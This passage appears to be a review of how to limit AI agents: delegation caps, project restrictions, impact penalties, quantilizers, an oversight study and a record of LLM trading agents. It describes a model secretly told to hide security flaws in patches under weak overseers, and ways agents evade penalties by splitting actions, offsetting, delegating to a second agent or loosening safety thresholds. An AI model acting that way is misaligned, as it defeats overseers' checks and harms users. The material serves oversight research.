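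Compromises between these two rules give no better guarantee, because any fixed rule that responds to the agent's information exposes the principal to the full bias in some state. With the shop's $75 cap, for example, the worst-case loss is 0.0625, the same as with no cap. The AI still overspends by $25 on quiet days, and the cap leaves it $25 short on the busiest day. The cap's advantage in the earlier table came entirely from knowing the probabilities.

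Randomizing the limits reduces the worst-case loss. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 0.5, which for the shop means an AI that wants to overspend by $50. The shop fixes the budget at $25 one time in three and otherwise lets the AI choose anything from $50 to $100. The fixed budget is too low for busy days and the range starts too high for quiet ones, but with a random mix, neither kind of day always gets the limit that suits it badly. The worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

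The best randomized rule has three parts:

- A default size that is always available, a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).
- A gap above the default, reaching at least to 2b − a₀, which the agent may never use.
- Sometimes a range above the gap, with a floor and ceiling drawn at random.

The gap stops the agent from going slightly above the default when the right size is small. When the right size is large, the agent is willing to choose a size above the gap if the draw offers a range. He and colleagues compare this to a firm that keeps investment at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle, then provides a much larger budget.

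The worst-case loss under this rule is a₀². For a bias of $50, the default is $40.80 and the loss is 0.166, a third lower than under any fixed rule. For the shop's original bias of $25, the default is $24.38, the gap ends at about $25.62, and the loss falls only from 0.0625 to 0.0594. That gain seems too small to justify a lottery. The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have, which may be a more useful result for AI.

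The best rule also depends on what the principal knows. Jia assumes that the principal knows the average of the agent's preferred size but not its distribution. If that average exceeds the bias, the best rule is a cap drawn at random, with no gap. It guarantees the principal a strictly better result than any fixed cap does. If the principal knows the full distribution, a random cap can't beat the best fixed one.

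Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, though banks have randomized extensions of credit lines in field experiments. These models also assume a single draw that both sides accept. An AI that could resubmit a request after drawing a strict cap would keep doing so until it drew a generous one, so the randomization would no longer protect anyone.

### Choosing among projects

Limits on which action an agent may choose need a different model, because options such as campaigns or mergers can't be ordered from small to large. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) provided one in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list of later work, calls it the first discrete-choice model of delegation. In the model, the principal first announces which projects it will allow. The agent has a finite number of projects and proposes one. The principal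 can check what the proposed project is worth to each side but doesn't know what else the agent could have proposed.

Approving every worthwhile project is usually a mistake. Suppose the shop's AI always finds a flashy campaign worth $1 to the shop, and half the time it also finds a plain one worth $6. The AI prefers the flashy campaign because it draws more clicks. If the shop allows both, it always gets the flashy one and earns $1. If it bans the flashy campaign, it earns $6 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $3 on average. The ban raises the shop's average earnings as long as the AI finds the plain campaign more than one time in six.

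Armstrong and Vickers proved a general version of this. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that it would gladly accept on their own. The best rule sets a minimum benefit to the principal, and the more the agent stands to gain from a project, the further that minimum rises above the principal's break-even level. Their original example was merger policy. A regulator that cares about both companies and consumers may do better by blocking every merger that hurts consumers, since firms will otherwise propose the most profitable merger they can find. However, the regulator will then sometimes block the only good merger available.

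Under fairly mild conditions, the principal should allow a smaller share of projects when the agent has more of them to choose from. If this carries over to AI, a system that can find more options needs stricter approval rules even if its goals haven't changed. But if the agent has to work to find projects, the principal may want to allow some it would otherwise reject, to keep the agent searching.

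*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies a similar problem without known probabilities. If the agent proposes one project, the best rule approves it for certain when it is good enough for the principal. Otherwise, the rule approves it with a probability that falls as the agent's gain rises, which gives the agent a reason not to hide projects that are better for the principal. Letting the agent propose several projects improves the principal's guarantee, and two are enough if they are the one the agent wants to push and the one the principal likes best.

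The two kinds of limit require different knowledge. To set the budget cap, the shop needs an estimate of the AI's bias and of how often large budgets are right, but it never has to judge whether a particular budget was justified. To restrict campaigns in Armstrong and Vickers's model, the shop must be able to assess each campaign the AI proposes.

### One line, one bias, one decision

The cap result depends on being able to order sizes from smallest to largest, as with amounts of money. An agent's access to files and tools often can't be ordered this way, because each of two sets of permissions may include something the other lacks.

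The model also assumes that the agent has one stable bias and that the principal knows it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this unrealistic for AI systems. They argue that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense despite significant misalignment if the AI knows enough more than the principal. The shop's AI, for example, overspends by a quarter of the whole range, but giving it full freedom works better than fixing the budget because it can see demand.

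A cap can still be useful if the shop is moderately wrong about the bias. If the shop sets a $75 cap and the true bias is only $10, the cap raises the average loss from 0.010 to 0.012. If the true bias is $40, the same cap cuts the loss from 0.160 to 0.083, about nine tenths of the reduction that the best cap would bring. In this example, overestimating the bias raises the loss much less than having no cap can.

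*Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI that wants either to help its designer or to hurt them. If the shop's AI were hostile, it would pick whichever allowed budget was furthest from the right one. The average loss would be 0.58 if it could spend anything from $0 to $100, 0.44 with the $75 cap, 0.21 with the two-item menu and 0.083 with a fixed $50. The cap does much worse than the two-item menu partly because it still lets the AI spend nothing on the busiest day. The argument for a cap over a short menu therefore applies to an AI that wants to spend somewhat too much, but not to one that wants the opposite of what its users want.

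Finally, the model treats each decision separately. It leaves out agents that, like the betting models, change their behaviour after wins or losses. It also leaves out how small excesses add up. Under the $75 cap, the shop's AI overspends by $12.50 a day on average, or $375 over 30 days, without ever breaking the cap.

Models with several decisions give reasons for limits that tie the decisions together. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent with the same bias in two decisions. The principal does better than with separate caps by letting the agent go higher on one decision if it accepts less on the other. This holds even when the bias is so large that separate rules would leave the agent no discretion. The best trade-off is more complicated than a cap on the sum. Under different assumptions about the probabilities, Frankel found in 2016 that the best rule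 restricts a weighted sum of the actions, which is close to a cumulative limit.

These gains depend on what the principal knows. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) assume that the principal knows neither how likely each state is nor how the states of different decisions are related. Under this assumption, if the two sides' preferences follow a similar pattern in every decision, limiting each decision separately gives the principal as good a worst-case guarantee as linking them.

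## Penalties for large effects on the world

A limit on each decision helps only if it limits the right quantity. A cap derived from a known bias holds down the shop's advertising budget, but the shop's AI could stay under $75 a day and still ruin the shop's reputation with misleading videos. Research on impact penalties starts from harms like this. An impact penalty reduces a system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world compared with a baseline, usually the world in which it does nothing.

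### Extreme values under a proxy objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, warned that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Those variables may include something people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with every one of them. The attributes compete for resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The designers write an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and a robot then increases that objective for as long as it can.

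If this process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective counts only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

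Whether that is a disaster depends on where the system started and how low the floors are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level u, whatever algorithm the robot uses. For every u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give utility of at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The floor of at least one unmentioned attribute must also be low enough.

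Neth objects to both conditions. High floors can prevent the harm. For example, a recommender that started with a total of 12 would improve to 14.1. Compactness fails whenever utility has a lowest possible value, but a bad proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The first theorem then implies that the robot ends up making things worse. A recommender that starts with a total of 18 meets this condition, because no state without diversity exceeds 17.3. This version seems easier to accept, but it still describes only the long run, not how soon the harm arrives.

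An objective can also cover everything and still misjudge a single state. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an AI that sets two railway switches. Its objective matches people's values for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A strong enough optimizer chooses the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective with this flaw, wrong about only one state, exists in any finite world where people consider no state perfect. They don't show that training is likely to produce one.

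### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell an AI about their values to rule out catastrophe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, without any knowledge, falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective has detailed knowledge of the world and rearranges it. They focus on worlds where the second robot does far more damage, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† set between the values of the two robots' outcomes.

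To stay above the threshold, the objective must provably carry at least D/p bits of information about people's values. Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far V† lies above ε, the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. Designers must describe a safe outcome and about 1/p alternatives, because the first outcome will probably be unattainable.

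The result depends heavily on how small these numbers are. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, with terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption to allow perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters. An AI that generalizes more broadly might need much less information.

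The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for departing from the best uninformed behaviour instead of letting it maximize freely. Even if the objective carries very little information, the agent then does better than the uninformed default for some objective and some strength of optimization. The theorem requires only that some of the default policies may be better than others, so that a slight tilt towards the better ones helps. It doesn't identify the right strength, and the gain could be tiny.

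### Subtracting a penalty

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain on the objective would be a real gain if the robot kept every attribute the objective leaves out at its present value and the objective valued the others correctly. But designers can't tell a robot to preserve attributes they haven't listed, so penalty methods instead discourage large changes of any kind.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form:

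U = u − μR.

The AI maximizes U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, such as making paperclips, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. Armstrong and Levinstein insist that u must have an upper bound. If u simply counted paperclips, a large enough factory could outweigh the penalty for building it. Suppose instead that u rises from 0 to a maximum of 1 when the AI has made 1,000 paperclips. Doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty, so the AI never accepts an impact greater than 1/μ. The AI should also be able to get close to the bound without much difficulty.

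To measure R, they compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which the signal to switch it on never arrived. One of their proposals uses billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. This R can't exceed 1, so μ has to be larger than the whole range of u. With a smaller μ, the gain in u could outweigh the penalty for even the greatest possible impact.

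A later measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that an action puts out of reach. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review it along with other proposals. In a deterministic world, the reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is slightly below 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

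(1/|S|) · Σ max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0).

With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state three steps away has 0.73. A robot that moves a vase makes some states a few steps farther away. If it breaks the vase, the reachability of every state with an intact vase drops to zero.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the method, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

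R(a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅).

R(a) is now the ordinary reward, and λ is the penalty weight. Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing. The division removes the effect of the units used to score the goals. Because the formula uses absolute changes, it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable, which discourages the agent from collecting money or power it doesn't need.

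Turner first tested AUP in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. The agents did their tasks and kept their options open, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Turner then tested it in SafeLife, which has larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules. AUP worked there too, with little overhead and without hurting performance on the task. These results date from around 2020, and the agents were far simpler than today's language-model agents.

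### Three budgets and two other goals

Suppose the shop's AI can spend nothing, $20, $50 or $100 on today's video ads, and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers add two auxiliary goals: restocking the shelves this week and filling the shop on Saturday. If the AI spends nothing, it could score 10 on either goal. Spending $50 uses up cash for restocking but helps fill the shop, so the score it could reach falls by 3 on the first goal and rises by 3 on the second. The penalty before weighting is therefore (3 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 0.3.

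| Budget | Reward | Restocking | Saturday | Penalty | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 20 | Score at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| $20 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 0.1 | 3 | **2** | −1 |
| $50 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 0.3 | **4** | 1 | −8 |
| $100 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 0.7 | 2 | −5 | −26 |

With no penalty, the AI spends $100. As the penalty's weight λ rises, it switches to $50 at λ = 5, to $20 at λ = 15 and to nothing at λ = 40. The AI can still choose any of the budgets at every weight.

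### Small commands with large effects

The penalty rises with the budget here only because larger budgets happen to change more. It depends on an action's effect, whereas a cap limits the size of the command. Suppose the AI could also pay a $500 deposit that the shop can reclaim at any time. The deposit is five times the largest advertising budget, but the penalty is zero because both auxiliary goals stay at 10. Deleting the customer list costs nothing and takes a one-word command. If the deletion lowers the Saturday goal from 10 to 0, the penalty is 0.5, more than for $50 of ads.

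A spending cap would block the deposit and allow the deletion. Marklund and colleagues give a more serious example of a small command. A coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The edit might be a few characters long, but it creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

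An impact penalty therefore doesn't need separate rules for the choice of action and its size. It applies to the complete action, so a destructive choice that spends little money can be penalized as heavily as an oversized budget. The drawback is that someone has to predict the action's effect. A payment system can enforce a $75 cap by checking one number, which requires no knowledge of advertising, but a penalty is only as good as the model of the world used to predict the effect. Most of these proposals use the AI's own model.

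Some effects cannot be predicted by any model. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that swings a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. They argue that this should count as low impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same and nobody could have predicted it. Their measures therefore compare what one could expect beforehand, so they do not penalize such accidents.

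Effects also have no natural unit. An AI's actions might shift the Earth very slightly and, over a billion years, noticeably alter the orbits of the planets. Naiff and Goel point out that killing every human would be trivial by comparison if effects were measured by the mass displaced. Any useful measure has to reflect some of what people care about, so penalties reduce, but don't remove, the need to specify human values.

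### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, limit optimization without measuring impact. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to use such designs. They describe a q-quantilizer as an agent that selects from the top q proportion of actions. These actions come from a distribution that people already trust, such as the daily budgets a careful manager has set in the past. With q = 0.1, the AI would rank those budgets by expected clicks and pick one at random from the top tenth.

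The AI is at most 1/q times as likely as the manager to choose any given action. If one in 1,000 of the manager's budgets would do serious damage, the AI picks a damaging one at most 1% of the time, however many clicks it is predicted to bring. A maximizer would pick a damaging budget every time if it had the highest predicted clicks. The protection weakens with repeated use, and over 100 independent draws, the chance of picking at least one damaging budget could reach 63%. The AI also can't find a good budget that the manager would never have tried.

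Developers already use a related method when they train language models. During reinforcement learning, they often penalize a model for drifting from its pretrained version, as Marklund and colleagues note.

### Choosing a baseline

Penalties need a baseline, and each obvious choice creates a bad incentive. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI is penalized for changes that people make and has a reason to prevent them. The shop's AI might try to stop the manager from rearranging the shelves.

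Comparing the actual world with one in which the AI never acted avoids this but creates a problem researchers call offsetting. Once the ads have brought in orders, the AI can reduce its penalty by cancelling those orders, because that brings the world closer to one in which it never acted. A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing from now on. The orders are then part of the baseline, so cancelling them would count as an impact.

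Doing nothing isn't always safe. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing would make it crash. Designers can use a safe default, such as slowing down and stopping, instead of inaction as the baseline. A comparison one step ahead also misses effects that appear later. Designers can extend it by simulating a period of inaction after each option, but the period has to be long enough to include the harm.

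Some offsetting is also desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the AI plans over a limited period and compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start of that period. It would then close the door without trying to reverse what it did last year.

### Setting the weight

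The weight must be high enough to keep the AI from being dangerous but low enough to let it act. In the shop, any λ between 15 and 40 gives a $20 budget, but the designers wouldn't know that range in advance. They could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful.

Lowering the weight λ gradually works in the example because the AI starts by spending $20. It can fail if the smallest action earns too little reward, because the AI may then skip that action and start with a larger one. If $20 of ads earned a reward of 2 instead of 4, the AI would never choose that budget at any weight. It would go straight from spending nothing to spending $50 as λ fell below about 23.

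### Splitting a large action

An AI may also be able to lower its penalty by dividing an action into parts. Suppose an action of size x has a penalty of xᵖ and the AI divides it into n equal parts. If the penalty treats each part as a separate action, the total is

n · (x/n)ᵖ = n^(1−p) · xᵖ.

With p = 2, ten payments of $10 incur a tenth of the penalty for one payment of $100. With p = 1, splitting makes no difference. With p = ½, splitting makes the total penalty about three times as high, so the AI has a reason to combine small actions into a large one. Splitting an action lowers the total penalty whenever the penalty is zero at zero and strictly convex, meaning that it rises ever faster with size. The shop's penalty is of this kind. Five budgets of $20, each with a penalty of 0.1, total 0.5, while one budget of $100 has a penalty of 0.7.

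Splitting a large action into small ones avoids the penalty only if the baseline moves as the AI acts. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth payment of $10 counts as a total change of $100, so the AI gains nothing by dividing the payment. But a fixed baseline brings back the incentive to cancel the orders. For money, this is easy to solve, because a cumulative limit can keep a running total outside the penalty. Effects on the world are harder to add up, though small actions can accumulate into large ones, as they have in automated trading and on the Boeing 737 MAX.

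An agent might also avoid a penalty by passing the work to another system. Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can build a second agent and let that one become powerful, because the formula measures only what the first agent can do. Penalties for losing abilities don't have this loophole. AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the loophole could weaken its protection against acquiring power. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it avoids the loophole but doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power.

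Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a different way to control accumulated change. If the robot changes the world at a speed below ε, and people revise its objective at intervals of δ, it can move the world by at most εδ between revisions. They prove that utility rises at each stage if this distance is small enough, the robot doesn't waste resources, and the current objective covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. The limit applies to total change over a period, so the robot can't get around it by splitting a large action into smaller ones. But Neth points out that people would have to know how much they value attributes that they may be unable to measure. Neth suggests a less demanding alternative, in which people watch whether things are getting worse overall and, if so, stop the AI and write a better objective. This alternative doesn't guarantee improvement, and it works only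 if the AI lets people switch it off.

### Tuning the weight on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, brought the AUP penalty to language-model agents in May 2026. Designers usually can't calculate how an edit to a program changes an agent's ability to pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati replace those calculations with scores from overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models. Each overseer i gives a score qᵢ(a) to every proposed action and to a safe fallback a₀. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

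U(a) − λ · Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where U(a) is the agent's own score for the action.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and automatically changes the weight λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss that people are willing to accept and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action, so λ has no net change when one action in 20 is harmful.

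The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch, using up to 4, 8 and 12 turns respectively. The minimal patch was the fallback. With 50% probability, the model received secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random project files, but didn't know what kind of flaw to look for.

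For comparison, the last column of the table shows what choosing at random between the minimal and the thorough patch would solve on average, with the odds set to let through the same share of flawed patches. These values are calculated from the published figures.

| Rule | Flawed patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
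| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but it solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than the random choice would have. The overseers apparently did little to separate flawed patches from sound ones. This may be because the formula uses an absolute value, which penalizes a patch that overseers rate far better than the minimal one as much as a patch they rate far worse.

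Tuning doesn't require knowing how often the thorough patch is flawed, whereas setting the right odds for the random choice does. When Overman and Bayati raised the probability of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through a run, their method stayed within about 2 percentage points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote among the overseers went well above the target.

They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. In one game, an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, so the restriction did not measurably reduce the reward. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, slightly above the target, and the reward fell to 39.5. An agent that always took the safest option earned 35.0.

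Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the fallback. The second term shrinks as actions accumulate. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations, but it assumes that the fallback never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If they gave a flawed patch exactly the same scores as the minimal one, no weight would stop it. The system also has to find out about each loss. A delay in finding out only lengthens the start-up period, but a flaw that nobody ever finds counts as a success and lowers the weight.

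The guarantee covers the average loss, and no single loss can count for more than 1. In the software test, a patch that exposed every customer's data would have counted the same as one that wrote too much to a log file. Nineteen clean patches would have brought the weight back down after either one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend using it alongside checks on individual actions.

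## Position size in automated trading

A trader whose balance has reached zero can't win the money back on the next trade, so a method that controls only the average loss, as Overman and Bayati's does, gives traders little protection. Traders therefore decide separately which asset to buy and how much of it to hold, which is the position size. The first decision requires knowing only that a trade is more likely to gain than to lose. The second also requires estimating how big the advantage is, how widely the price swings, and how much money would remain after a run of losses. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, likewise treats finding profitable trades, dividing money among them and controlling risk as three separate functions of a trading agent.

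### The Kelly rule

Suppose a trader can make the same bet over and over. It wins with probability p and then earns r dollars for every dollar staked. Otherwise the trader loses the stake. The trader stakes a fixed share f of the current balance each time, so a win multiplies the balance by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins, the starting balance has grown by a factor of

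(1 + rf)^W · (1 − f)^(n − W).

Over many bets, W/n settles close to p. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n then gives the growth rate per bet:

G(f) = p · ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f).

The slope of G is pr/(1 + rf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at

f* = p − (1 − p)/r.

This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. For the slot machine in the betting experiment, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so f* is −0.05. A negative share means the best stake is zero. For a bet at even odds (r = 1) with a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of the balance.

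The table shows results for a trader who starts with $100 and makes this second bet 100 times. The median is the result with exactly 60 wins.

| Share staked | Growth per bet | Median final balance | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | $450 | $725 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 50% | −3.3% | $3.34 | $1.4 million |
| 60% | −8.1% | $0.02 | $8.4 million |

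The trader has an advantage in every row, but it no longer helps above a stake of about 39%. At a 60% stake, the trader usually ends up with two cents. The average balance keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky runs end with enormous balances.

An AI trained to maximize average profit would stake its whole balance every time on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, since each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents to the average. It would have a 0.6% chance of still having money after ten bets. Its owner, who wants the account to survive, would also take the bet but would stake less. The AI's wrong objective would therefore show only in the size of its stakes, not in which bets it accepts.

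A modest misjudgement can also cause a large error in position size. A trader who thinks the chance of winning is 75% when it is actually 60% will stake 50% of their capital under the Kelly rule, and will typically turn $100 into about $3. A trader who is 15 points too pessimistic won't bet and will keep the $100.

Investments produce a range of returns, not just a win or a loss. If a position worth L times the trader's wealth earns an average return of m per period with variance s², the trader's wealth grows at a rate of approximately Lm − L²s²/2 when returns are small. Growth is highest when L is m/s² and falls to zero at twice that. Because variance is the square of volatility (the typical size of price swings), the best position in an asset that is twice as volatile is a quarter as large if the average return is the same.

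### A six-month record of language-model traders

Language models that trade for real users seem to ignore this. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which T.J. Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group published in September 2026, covers two trading platforms the group built. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March. On the second, about 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures from June to August. These contracts track an asset's price, and a trader has to put up only part of a position's value.

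The findings on size come from 6,400 positions on the second platform. Leverage is the value of a position divided by the margin, which is the money the trader puts up for it. At five times leverage, $1,000 of margin supports a $5,000 position. If the price then moves nearly 20% against the trader, the margin is gone and the exchange closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours.

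| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

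Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile group than in the calmest, but median leverage was the same in all six groups. If expected returns were equal, the formula above would give positions about 32 times smaller in the most volatile group than in the calmest, but the agents' positions were somewhat larger. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they made up 74% of gross losses.

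Barton and colleagues also compared the quality of the agents' entries (which asset they bought or sold, and when) by applying the same exit rule to all of them. Entry quality was about equal in all six groups, so the researchers attribute the worse results in volatile markets to sizing rather than selection.

The evidence that leverage mismatched to volatility caused the liquidations is weaker than the first and last groups alone suggest. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.6% by the third group and then stopped rising, although volatility more than doubled after that. Strategy and trading frequency evidently mattered a great deal too. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held roughly 11% of positions, which implies that about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with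 1.4% for all other agents. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

The median is also a poor guide to the positions that failed. At five times leverage, a move of nearly 20% wipes out a position, and in the calmest group that is more than 60 times the typical hourly move. Agents in one August sample usually closed their positions after about two hours. Many of the liquidated positions were therefore probably open for much longer than usual or had much higher leverage than the median, but the published figures don't show which.

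The decision to exit a position is a third possible source of harm, besides size and selection. Barton and colleagues compared each position's actual result with what it would have earned under a fixed bracket, an order that closes a position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. With position sizes unchanged, the bracket would have improved the result by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. A good deal of the harm was therefore avoidable by limiting how much each position could lose, without limiting how much the agent could buy.

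Even where entry quality was equal, it was not good. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades in the August sample, compared with 50% for a group of human retail traders. Between early June and late July, the agents lost $217,000, much of it simulated, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Smaller positions would have slowed these losses, but the Kelly formula gives a position size of zero for a trader with no advantage.

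The agents could trade roughly 100 assets, but the platform's display strongly influenced which ones they bought. A displayed list of nine assets (the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded) accounted for 46.5% of entries, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which wasn't.

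### Who set the leverage

Users, rather than the models, may have determined much of the leverage. They gave each agent a risk setting from 1 to 5, and each step up added 0.425 to its leverage on average, a difference of 1.7 between the lowest and highest settings. Users could also write instructions in plain language, and when they named a leverage, the agents followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Differences between individual agents, which include everything their users had told them, explained 60% of the variation in leverage.

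Barton and colleagues call leverage "essentially a configuration constant". If that's right, the flat median shows mainly that users didn't adjust their settings to the market and that the models didn't correct for it. It is weak evidence about what a model would do with full control over size. A fair test would fix leverage for some agents and let others choose it within the same cap, as the slot-machine experiment did with stakes.

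To make the models consider size, the researchers prompted them to calculate how far the price would have to move to liquidate their position and to state this distance before each trade. The agents stated it in 45% of cases but chose the same sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2% without one. Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance is a sign of an aggressive trade, which seems more likely than the calculation doing harm. Because the agents decided whether to comply, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

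The proposed remedy is to have the software that places the orders adjust leverage to volatility, but Barton and colleagues report no test of this. Such software also needs checking. On their own platform, a technical limit left 24 of the 35 positions opened in one 48-hour period without the protective order each was supposed to have.

The record has other limitations. The platforms' operators wrote it, and outsiders can't inspect the raw data. Most accounts on the second platform were simulated, so their trades never moved the market price. The simulation also liquidated positions about half as readily as the real exchange would, so real accounts would probably have fared worse. Nearly all the active agents used one model, Qwen3.7-plus, but a better model might not have helped. When the researchers replayed 416 recorded situations with three models (Qwen3.7-plus, a close relative of it,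 and Claude Fable 5), they found no measurable difference in decision quality.

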